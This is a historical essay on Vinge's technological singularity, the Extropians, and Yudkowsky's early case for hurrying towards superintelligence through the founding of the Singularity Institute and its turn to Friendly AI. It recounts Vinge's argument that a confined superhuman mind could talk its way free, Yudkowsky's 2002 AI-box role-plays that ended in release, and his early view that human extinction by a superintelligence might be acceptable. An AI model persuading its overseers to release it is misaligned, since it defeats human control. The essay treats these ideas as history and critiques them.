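# From singularitarianism to AI risk: Yudkowsky's early writings and the Singularity Institute, 1996–2013

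## Vinge's singularity and the Extropians

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer best known for arguing that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone unless its builders took extraordinary care. But in 1996, aged 17, he wrote an essay urging humanity to hurry towards the "technological singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. People who shared that aim came to call themselves Singularitarians. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a self-improving AI, and within about three years he had decided that his earlier designs would have killed everyone. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

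Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found it alarming as well as attractive. Much of the early discussion took place among the Extropians, a movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and wanted that technology soon.

### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and had been speaking about the singularity since the 1980s. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium near Cleveland, and NASA printed the paper in the proceedings. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

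Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that were awake and more intelligent than any person. A large network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

All of these routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date mostly on that trend. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

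Forecasts of this kind depend on how closely machine intelligence follows hardware progress, and Vinge knew that the link was loose. He expected the software to need many false starts, so the first self-aware machines would arrive well after hardware overtook the brain. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than usually assumed, in which case the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever become self-aware.

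Vinge expected progress to speed up, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because natural selection tests each design in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind able to run such trials much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. It could also work on creating still more intelligent minds, which would arrive after a shorter interval. Developments that people had thought were a million years away might then come within a century.

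On this account, prediction fails because the people making the predictions are no longer the most intelligent actors. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when they tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, or grow and shrink to suit a problem, and ordinary ideas of a self would not fit them.

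The word "singularity" is a metaphor from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a smooth, simple model stops working. Vinge later stressed that he never meant that anything would become infinite.

### Avoidance, confinement and rules

Without urging anyone to hurry, Vinge argued that nobody could stop the singularity if it was possible. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlawed the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

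Vinge then discussed two safeguards that he connected with Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) widely known. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically, or bind them with rules, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge challenged physical confinement with a thought experiment. If you were locked in your house with only a narrow data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

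Vinge objected on commercial grounds to built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous product. He did not try to show that such rules were impossible to write, and he called the dream of a willing servant with a thousand times one's own abilities a wonderful one.

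If neither prevention nor confinement worked, Vinge wrote, the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman minds might treat people as people treat animals, or keep minds of human ability as components in larger machines. But humans would start the process, much as a small disturbance starts an avalanche, so they had some freedom to set its initial conditions, though it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

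Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI. He also thought it would be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he proposed projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. By the end of the essay, he was no longer sure it was safer. He worried that amplified individuals could form a sinister elite. Evolution had also disposed humans to deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human mind with a core of "fang and talon".

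### Good's intelligence explosion and the three meanings of "singularity"

The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described the runaway machine self-improvement in Vinge's essay, and Vinge quoted him at length. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

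Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had said that the explosion could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the runaway, and wrote that a machine of that kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is a little unfair, since Good had raised the possibility of human extermination in the 1959 lecture.

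By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described a modest core and a strong version of each claim.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
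| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee what a superhuman one will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

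The arithmetic behind the strong version of the intelligence explosion comes from nuclear fission. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* others of the same size. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement yields an average of ten in all, counting itself, before the process dies out. If *k* is above 1, the number keeps growing until it meets a physical limit. Much of the later debate about how fast an AI could improve itself is in effect about the size of *k* and whether it stays above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

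Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curve of computer power to 2099, for example, means making a prediction that is impossible under the event horizon view and assuming a pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Vinge's essay draws on all three meanings. He took his dates from a smooth curve, the point beyond which the future is unknowable from the limits of prediction, and the idea of runaway intelligence from Good. Yudkowsky identified the event horizon as the original sense of "singularity", and superhuman intelligence was the part Vinge cared about. Without it, Vinge thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

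### The Extropians

Some of the keenest readers of Vinge's idea were Extropians. Tom Morrow, one of the movement's two founders, coined "extropy" in January 1988 as a counterpart to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, to suggest movement towards greater information. He and Max More published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* that year, as More (2000) confirmed in a message to the Extropians' mailing list. They later founded the Extropy Institute, with More as its president. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the mailing list to 1991.

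A 1993 issue of *Extropy*, the Extropy Institute's magazine, gives a fair idea of the group's interests. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about life in cyberspace, Hal Finney explained how electronic cash could protect privacy, and J. Storrs Hall described computers built from molecular parts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was critical of the movement, reported in *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997. Outsiders tended to notice the Extropians' manners first. The Observer (1995) described their T-shirts, their special handshake, their greeting "Upward and Outward!" and the optimistic new names they took, such as that of More, an Englishman who had changed his name from O'Connor.

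The best source for the Extropians' doctrine is *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), which More revised in January 1996 and sent to the list that July. It set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More endorsed research to control ageing, "biostasis" (preserving the dead or dying in the hope of later revival) and uploading, the transfer of a personality from its biological body into a better one. He expected nanotechnology, space travel and free markets together to remove the limits on resources. His reading list included Drexler, Moravec, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and fiction by Vinge.

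People who held these hopes considered faster technology good unless someone could show otherwise. They saw ageing and death as problems that research could solve, so a delay of some decades could mean that people then alive died before they could benefit. More did not see scarcity or pollution as a reason to slow growth either, because he thought prices would encourage people to conserve and find substitutes. He also argued that nobody was competent to restrain growth, since market prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather, and central control suppresses the variety of experiments from which progress comes. He added that Extropians should treat problems as challenges and refuse to be guided by gloom.

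In opposing regulation, More promised to resist those who used state power to impose their own judgments of what was safe and effective in self-experimentation. This principle is most persuasive when someone tries an untested drug on himself, because he bears the risk. It is much less helpful when one group's experiment could kill everybody else, which was the case Vinge had described. More did write that Extropians favoured careful and cautious development of powerful technologies, but in the same sentence he promised not to stifle advancement.

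The singularity had only a small place in this creed. Max More mentioned it once, as a time when change would be too fast and too radical for anyone to see beyond it, an expectation he attributed to "some of us". Yudkowsky recalled in his 2007 essay that an old Extropian FAQ defined the word differently, as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow.

### Disagreement about Vinge

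In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought a more focused discussion of the singularity, because he thought conversations about it ranged so widely that they rarely examined any part of it critically. Hanson recounted in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

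Hanson himself doubted the runaway. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder than the last. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the design problems had become harder. He also argued that a faster mind makes certain kinds of work cheaper once, which raises output once but need not raise the rate of growth after that. In all his examples, schooling and tools improved while human brains stayed much the same, so the examples bear only indirectly on a machine that redesigns itself, but they are reason enough to expect anyone who assumes that *k* stays above 1 to justify the assumption.

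More was sceptical too, although he had written *The Extropian Principles*, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he argued that humans already had human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists had not yet worked out how to reach a higher level. Even a true superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible.

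Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, because it would be much safer. The worst case he could picture was an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first superintelligence would bring final victory and each taking greater risks as the race neared its end. He wrote that this might be a real extinction event. He also gave the sceptics an argument, suggesting that the effectiveness of software may rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, even exponential growth in hardware would produce no more than steady, linear progress in what computers can do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

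The most common complaint in the collection was about Vinge's claim that people cannot know what lies beyond the singularity. Hanson pointed out that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can, and so can learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. Vinge partly conceded. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

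Bostrom thought the future would depend on what the first superintelligences valued, and that they would get their values from their makers. He saw no reason why a sufficiently intelligent being should replace its goals with worthier ones. A superintelligence might devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. Yudkowsky, also among the thirteen, expected greater intelligence to bring better goals, and held that the singularity was both unavoidable and good. Vinge admitted that he was strongly drawn to agree with Yudkowsky, and that this made him wary. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that a good thing was also inevitable, and had succeeded whether or not it was true.

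## The case for reaching the singularity as fast as possible, 1996–2000

Yudkowsky first came across the idea of the singularity in a library copy of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. In a postscript to one story, Vinge wrote that creating greater-than-human intelligence would carry the world beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

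A few months later, Yudkowsky published his own essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians' list dated 18 November, along with "Algernon's Law", a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. In the essay he tried to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than human would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after they arrived. It included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He then ranked enhancing human intelligence first among the things to work on and AI last, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI.

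Some Extropians were already tired of the subject. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, passed on a complaint from Anders Sandberg, another list member, that too many Extropians saw the singularity as easy and inevitable. Sandberg thought its inevitability was no better supported than that of the dictatorship of the proletariat. Another complaint in the thread was that the idea could make people cultish and passive, since those who expect superhuman minds to solve everything may stop solving problems themselves.

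Yudkowsky answered the same day by dividing problems into two classes. People had to solve the "pre-Singularity" problems, such as nanotechnology, AI and the nature of consciousness, because nobody would reach the singularity otherwise. They could leave the "post-Singularity" problems, such as reviving the frozen dead, to the minds that came later. So the idea gave people more reason to work on what was in front of them. Sandberg was unpersuaded and guessed that it would make 95% of people passive. The following August, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, conceded that it could. A professor who worked on more efficient chickens had read the essay, liked it, and wondered aloud whether to retire. (Yudkowsky talked him out of it.)

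A serious flaw in Yudkowsky's division of problems was that the post-Singularity group included the question of whether the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical. He wrote that people needed only a rough answer to it, and that the answer was "of course".

### The speed argument

The best-known part of "Staring into the Singularity" is its opening, in which Yudkowsky asked what happens when AIs do the research that makes computers faster. In his argument, computing speed doubles every two years of work, so two years after AIs reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They then do the next two years' work in one year, and their speed doubles again. The next doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. The usual quotation comes from a later revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001). Papworth (2005) copied the passage on to a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky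 and Singularity*.

The intervals add up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think 1,024 times as fast as people, and about a day and a half remains before the four-year mark. An unlimited number of further doublings would fit into that day and a half. In the revised essay, Yudkowsky combined this calculation with the computing speeds of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power. He got a date of 2021 for the singularity and added that he would like to reach it sooner. In 1996 he had thought it quite possible that the singularity would come before the turn of the century.

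The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out a version of this argument in 1985, in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky's version was shorter and easier to remember, and he used it against Robin Hanson on the Extropians' list in November 1996. Hanson was already suggesting, as he would again in 1998, that each gain in intelligence might be harder than the last. Yudkowsky replied that recursive doubling would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

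Hanson had the stronger argument. Assuming that every doubling takes the same two years of thought presupposes that the task doesn't get harder, which is the point in dispute. If each doubling instead took twice as much thought as the one before (two subjective years, then four, then eight), the AIs would think twice as fast each time, so every doubling would still take two calendar years and progress would continue at the old pace. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, disputed even the starting point, arguing that growth in computer power was already levelling off and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

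Yudkowsky did not rely heavily on the argument. When Damien Sullivan, one of his most persistent critics on the list, doubted that it could predict anything, Yudkowsky answered that he was doing "memetic engineering", designing an idea to spread. Sullivan replied that the people most worth reaching were also the most likely to notice the weakness. By September 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the passage an illustration of positive feedback. He said that nothing justified an endless run of doublings, and that the scenario accounted for increases in speed but not in intelligence.

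Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the arithmetic ten years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, distinguishing engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could learn nothing from the design, the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, because their own thinking would still set the pace. But if the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips six doublings ahead would let them do everything 64 times as fast. Even a ten-year halt in chip progress would then last only about eight weeks by the calendar, because the engineers would do ten years of work in that time.

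Let *y* be elapsed subjective time and *t* calendar time. If computer speed grows exponentially with research, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, and the solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky said that none of this would actually happen, since physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time. Hanson commented that the model left out elements usually included in even the simplest models of economic growth.

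One such item is enough to keep growth from becoming infinite. Yudkowsky had assumed that robots would speed up along with the researchers. If building factories and testing chips instead took a fixed six months of each doubling, successive doublings would take 24 months, 15 months, about 10 months and so on, but never less than six. Growth would end up four times as fast as before, but it would still be exponential. The size of any speed-up therefore depends on how much of the research is thinking.

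In a reply to doubts Max More had raised in Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence mattered more than speed. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and rewrites itself to become smarter. Its intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its code uses that power. A smarter AI writes more efficient code, which makes it smarter again. If each gain yields another at least as large, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck while it could only tidy up its existing code, and to quickly pass human level once it understood its own architecture well enough to design new abilities.

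He was more candid about the weak point here than in his 1996 posts. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so there might be a universal obstacle at that level, in which case More "could be right". He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes and a much simpler biological process do that, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that redesigns itself would stop. This removes one reason to expect an obstacle at human level without giving a positive reason to expect the gains to keep growing.

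### The moral argument

A fast route to superintelligence is attractive only if the superintelligence does something good. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the argument with which he had tried to prove in 1997 that creating one was right. He worked from memory, warned that he did not trust the result, and declined to reread his old writings because it was too painful. The argument went roughly like this:

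1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or it has none and every outcome has a utility of zero.
2. If every outcome has a utility of zero, no choice is better than any other. That possibility drops out of the calculation, and people should act as if life has a meaning.
3. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
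4. A superintelligence could find the answer, and would act on it.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore right. If it wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do, or there would be no right thing to do and nobody could object.

The second step is ordinary decision theory. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning, and that in this case building a superintelligence is worth 50 and waiting is worth 20. In the other 90%, both are worth zero. Building then has an expected utility of 5 and waiting has 2, so building is the better choice, and the 90% case doesn't affect the comparison because it adds zero to both.

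Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that the argument does not depend on the meaningless case being worth zero. If both choices are worth 100 in that case, building scores 95 and the alternative 92, so building is still ahead by 3. Any case in which the two choices are equally good cancels out. He had been thinking of utility as a substance that the world might contain or lack, when it only expresses preferences between outcomes.

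The argument fails because it leaves out the possibility that human survival matters a great deal to humans even though no chain of reasoning would make every possible mind care about it. If this possibility gets 30 of the 90 percentage points, with building worth −100 because the machine kills everyone and waiting worth zero, then building now scores 5 − 30 = −25 and waiting still scores 2. The values in this case don't cancel out, and waiting becomes the better choice.

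Yudkowsky had missed this case because of the assumption behind step 4. He imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind clever enough to work it out, and assumed this force was what people mean by "right". But a machine could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and have no motive to do it.

Documents from the time support the main points of the reconstruction. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to the idea that life is meaningless and said that it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". The fourth step appears in the "Singularity-worship" thread, where he explained on 3 December 1996 that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to stop an itch, and dislikes the itch because evolution made itches unpleasant. He argued that a Power that questioned all its goals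 would find that such chains end in goals with no justification. It would then look for a goal that justified itself, which would hold for every mind. He therefore warned against building in anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which might interfere with the search and backfire badly.

Sullivan immediately asked how Yudkowsky could be ignorant of the Meaning and still assume that a Power that found it would be ethical. Yudkowsky had also written that if human lives had no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied, "I care," so the outcome would still matter to him in that case.

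Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the point a day before the tissue example, when he admitted that he could not rule out Powers not bound by ethics. Whether a Power obeyed the ethics it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself and how its pleasure centres worked. Both depend on how people build the machine, but at the time he gave only a "professional opinion" that any Power smart enough to threaten humanity would be bound by ethics.

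### Accepting extinction

By September 1998 Yudkowsky was less sure that people would survive the singularity, but no less committed to it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that he still expected the Powers to be ethical but no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He now distrusted his earlier belief that he would survive and become a Power, because it fitted his wishes so well. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race.

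He claimed that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of these dark outcomes were anywhere from 0% to 90%. He saw this as an advantage because he could consider arguments on either side without fearing where they led. He reasoned that extinction was certain in the long run anyway. Some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so he saw no point in delaying that choice, and he thought humanity might at least die giving birth to something greater.

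Ignoring the probabilities makes sense only if a later attempt would be no more likely to succeed than an early one. If a few decades of work could cut the risk from 90% to 10%, the probabilities would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky had learned to distrust his hope of survival, but he had not yet questioned his desire to hurry in the same way.

### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky also tried to turn the readers who agreed with him into a movement. A "Singularitarian" had been someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the word in *The Singularitarian Principles* to mean someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end.

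Four principles were part of the definition:

- **Singularity.** A Singularitarian's outlook takes its shape from the prospect of greater-than-human intelligence, though members could disagree about what would follow.
- **Activism.** A Singularitarian acts to make the singularity more likely, or at least has the will to.
- **Ultratechnology.** The singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. Anyone who expected it through magic or destiny was using the wrong word.
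- **Globalism.** A Singularitarian wants a singularity for all of humanity and is willing to share its fate. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind did not qualify. Yudkowsky drew a parallel with libertarians, who advocate liberty for everyone and not only for themselves.

Under Globalism, a person could be a Singularitarian even if he believed that the singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as he expected to die with everyone else.

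Five further principles described the movement without defining it. In one of them, "Solidarity", Yudkowsky argued against delaying the singularity. He wrote that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would also condemn many people then living to die of old age, and he added that his four grandparents were all alive and that he would like them to remain so. Finally, he argued that any significant delay would need coercion, which would drive the research to rogue states or terrorists.

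Yudkowsky did not want nanotechnology slowed down, even though he was convinced it would lead to a very short war across the whole planet. Under "Nonsuppression" he argued that a ban would leave the technology to outlaws and prepare the way for a law against AI. He also knew of people who believed the opposite of what he did, that nanotechnology was the key to the future and AI would exterminate humanity. He thought both sides would lose if each tried to suppress the other's technology. Finally, he could not be sure he was right, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. It was sensible to admit this uncertainty, but it should also have counted against rushing to build an AI.

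Yudkowsky dated the text 1 January 2000 but revised it in April 2001. He added the remarks on "Friendly AI", his later name for an AI designed to benefit humanity, after the institute was founded. In one of them he wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

### The Plan to Singularity

In 1999 and 2000 Yudkowsky also drew up a practical programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999), which proposed creating a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were a deadline rather than a forecast. He estimated that the seed AI had to be built by then to arrive before nanotechnological weapons, which he thought the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that sterilised the Earth. Neither the weapons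 nor the seed AI had appeared by 2010.

Yudkowsky thought a mind was so complex that any one project with a realistic budget would spend all its money writing and debugging its tools. He proposed that volunteers around the world develop the core architecture, "Aicore", as open-source software, like the Linux operating system. Companies would then build on it for profit. He advised against promising them machines to replace human experts, a promise the field had repeatedly failed to keep. Instead, he wanted to start with an intelligent debugger that made software cheaper to write. He argued that programming was the natural first skill for an AI because humans have no part of the brain devoted to code. A seed AI would also need that skill to improve itself. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new designs for computer chips and new ways to win a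 game.

Open development makes sense if any sufficiently intelligent machine will discover what is right and do it, because it then matters little who builds one first. Sullivan had also disputed this, writing in December 1996 that if Nazi scientists or paranoid survivalists triggered the singularity, everyone might die, whereas "nice" people might spare him.

The plan also covered politics. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly and wanted Singularitarians to oppose regulation of AI or, if they lost, to evade it. Certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program on computers all over the Internet, largely because such a public effort would invite protest and legislation. He wrote that the safest path relied on almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the singularity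 or believing in it, but admitted this was probably impossible. In 1996, by contrast, he had wanted the idea to reach most of the human race as soon as possible.

Yudkowsky proposed a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to pay for the work. It would start with one or two full-time developers and grants from private foundations. Later it would depend on Silicon Valley millionaires, since even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors. The institute would fund the first prototype, support the open-source programmers and eventually rent the supercomputers to run the seed AI.

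## The Singularity Institute and the turn to Friendly AI, 2000–2004

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity", which proposed an institute. That July he founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). They registered it as a nonprofit in the US state of Georgia. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, which follows the institute's own account, gives the registration date as 27 July, though some histories give 22 July. Brian Atkins provided the first money, and for some time individual donors were the only source of funds.

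The founders meant to write a seed AI themselves. In May 2000 Yudkowsky had released a paper on how to build one, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in which he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". By September he had marked large parts of the Plan obsolete, because the institute now existed and the new paper had changed his ideas about AI. In a note on the Plan, he wrote that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and that there might be no need to start an AI industry first.

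On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that donations were now tax-deductible. The Foresight Institute (2001), which promoted nanotechnology, published a fuller version. In it he said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman mind. He added that the Singularity Institute was studying Friendly AI and had begun to promote it to other AI projects.

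### Did the founders set out to accelerate AI?

The institute's tax form for 2000 gives its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording the institute used until 2006. This seems to contradict short histories, which often state that its founders wanted to accelerate AI and that it turned to the risks in 2005.

The institute probably wrote the form in 2001, since organisations normally complete an annual return after the year has ended. Yudkowsky had by then been working on Friendly AI for months, so the wording shows the institute's aims in 2001, but not necessarily its founders' aims in July 2000. The founders' plans from that summer are about building a superintelligence soon, so "accelerate" is a fair description of their original aim.

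In September 2000, Yudkowsky took a break from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write what he expected to be a small companion paper called "Friendly AI", so the date of 2005 is more than four years too late. The draft he released in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, was more than twice as long as the rest of the work combined. But for the first two years, concern about the danger did not slow the institute's plans, and Yudkowsky still wanted to have a friendly AI as soon as possible.

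### The first doubts, 2000–2001

Most of what is known about Yudkowsky's change of mind comes from essays he wrote in 2008. He warned that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

Yudkowsky wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that his doubt began with a small flaw in his 1997 moral argument. He believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right at all, and that nobody therefore had a justified reason to fight over the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life was meaningless*.

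Yudkowsky could have answered from his premises that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people who preferred to go on living even in a meaningless universe would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them, so there was a conflict of interest after all. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, probably had that preference, and Yudkowsky did not want him to pay for something he would regret.

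So Yudkowsky began to ask how a programmer could write a fallback morality into an AI, in case the AI found none by pure reasoning. He later thought his motive hardly mattered, because he was trying for the first time to specify a morality in terms a computer could use and could no longer leave that work to the superintelligence.

If Atkins was already funding the institute, this worry dates from late July 2000 at the earliest, and probably from before Yudkowsky started the companion paper in September. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message of 6 November 2000 broadly confirms this shift. He admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He wrote that he had got over this and could now describe the whole subject in terms of cause and effect.

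The message suggests a more complete break than he later remembered. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life turned out to be meaningless. Both accounts could be true if he had stopped relying on objective morality in his designs but still thought it probably existed.

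Having a contingency plan made it easier for Yudkowsky to admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, that he had been wrong without concluding that the project was hopeless. It also meant that he never reached a point where he had to rethink his strategy. Even after he dropped the assumption that superintelligence could do no harm, he still argued against restrictions on technology, favoured open research and planned to write code as soon as there was enough money. In July 2001 the institute formally began work on Flare, a programming language intended to help build the AI.

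### Creating Friendly AI

The finished version of the companion paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared on 15 June 2001 and was almost as long as a book. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail once the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine an AI by force.

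In 2002 Yudkowsky tested AI confinement in two role-playing sessions. He played an AI that could only talk, and another person played a gatekeeper who was supposed to keep it locked up. Timelines lists both sessions as ending with the AI's release. Two games between people are weak evidence about a real machine, but they did count against the view that nobody could ever be talked into releasing one.

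Much of the book is about the mistake of expecting human motives in a machine. Yudkowsky traced stories of war between humans and AIs to the social instincts of the people who tell them. Selfishness, he argued, is an evolved trait. Ancestors who looked after themselves and hit back when attacked tended to leave more descendants, but an AI has no such ancestors. It would not resent its makers or seize power out of pride unless somebody had built those motives in. (In the April draft, a heading described the idea of AIs staging a human-style political rebellion as "just plain silly".)

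By the same reasoning, an AI without inborn resentment has no inborn kindness either, so its designers have to supply everything that makes it friendly. They are likely to make mistakes, so Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the friendly thing even if one programmer had described it wrongly, and ideally even if all of them had.

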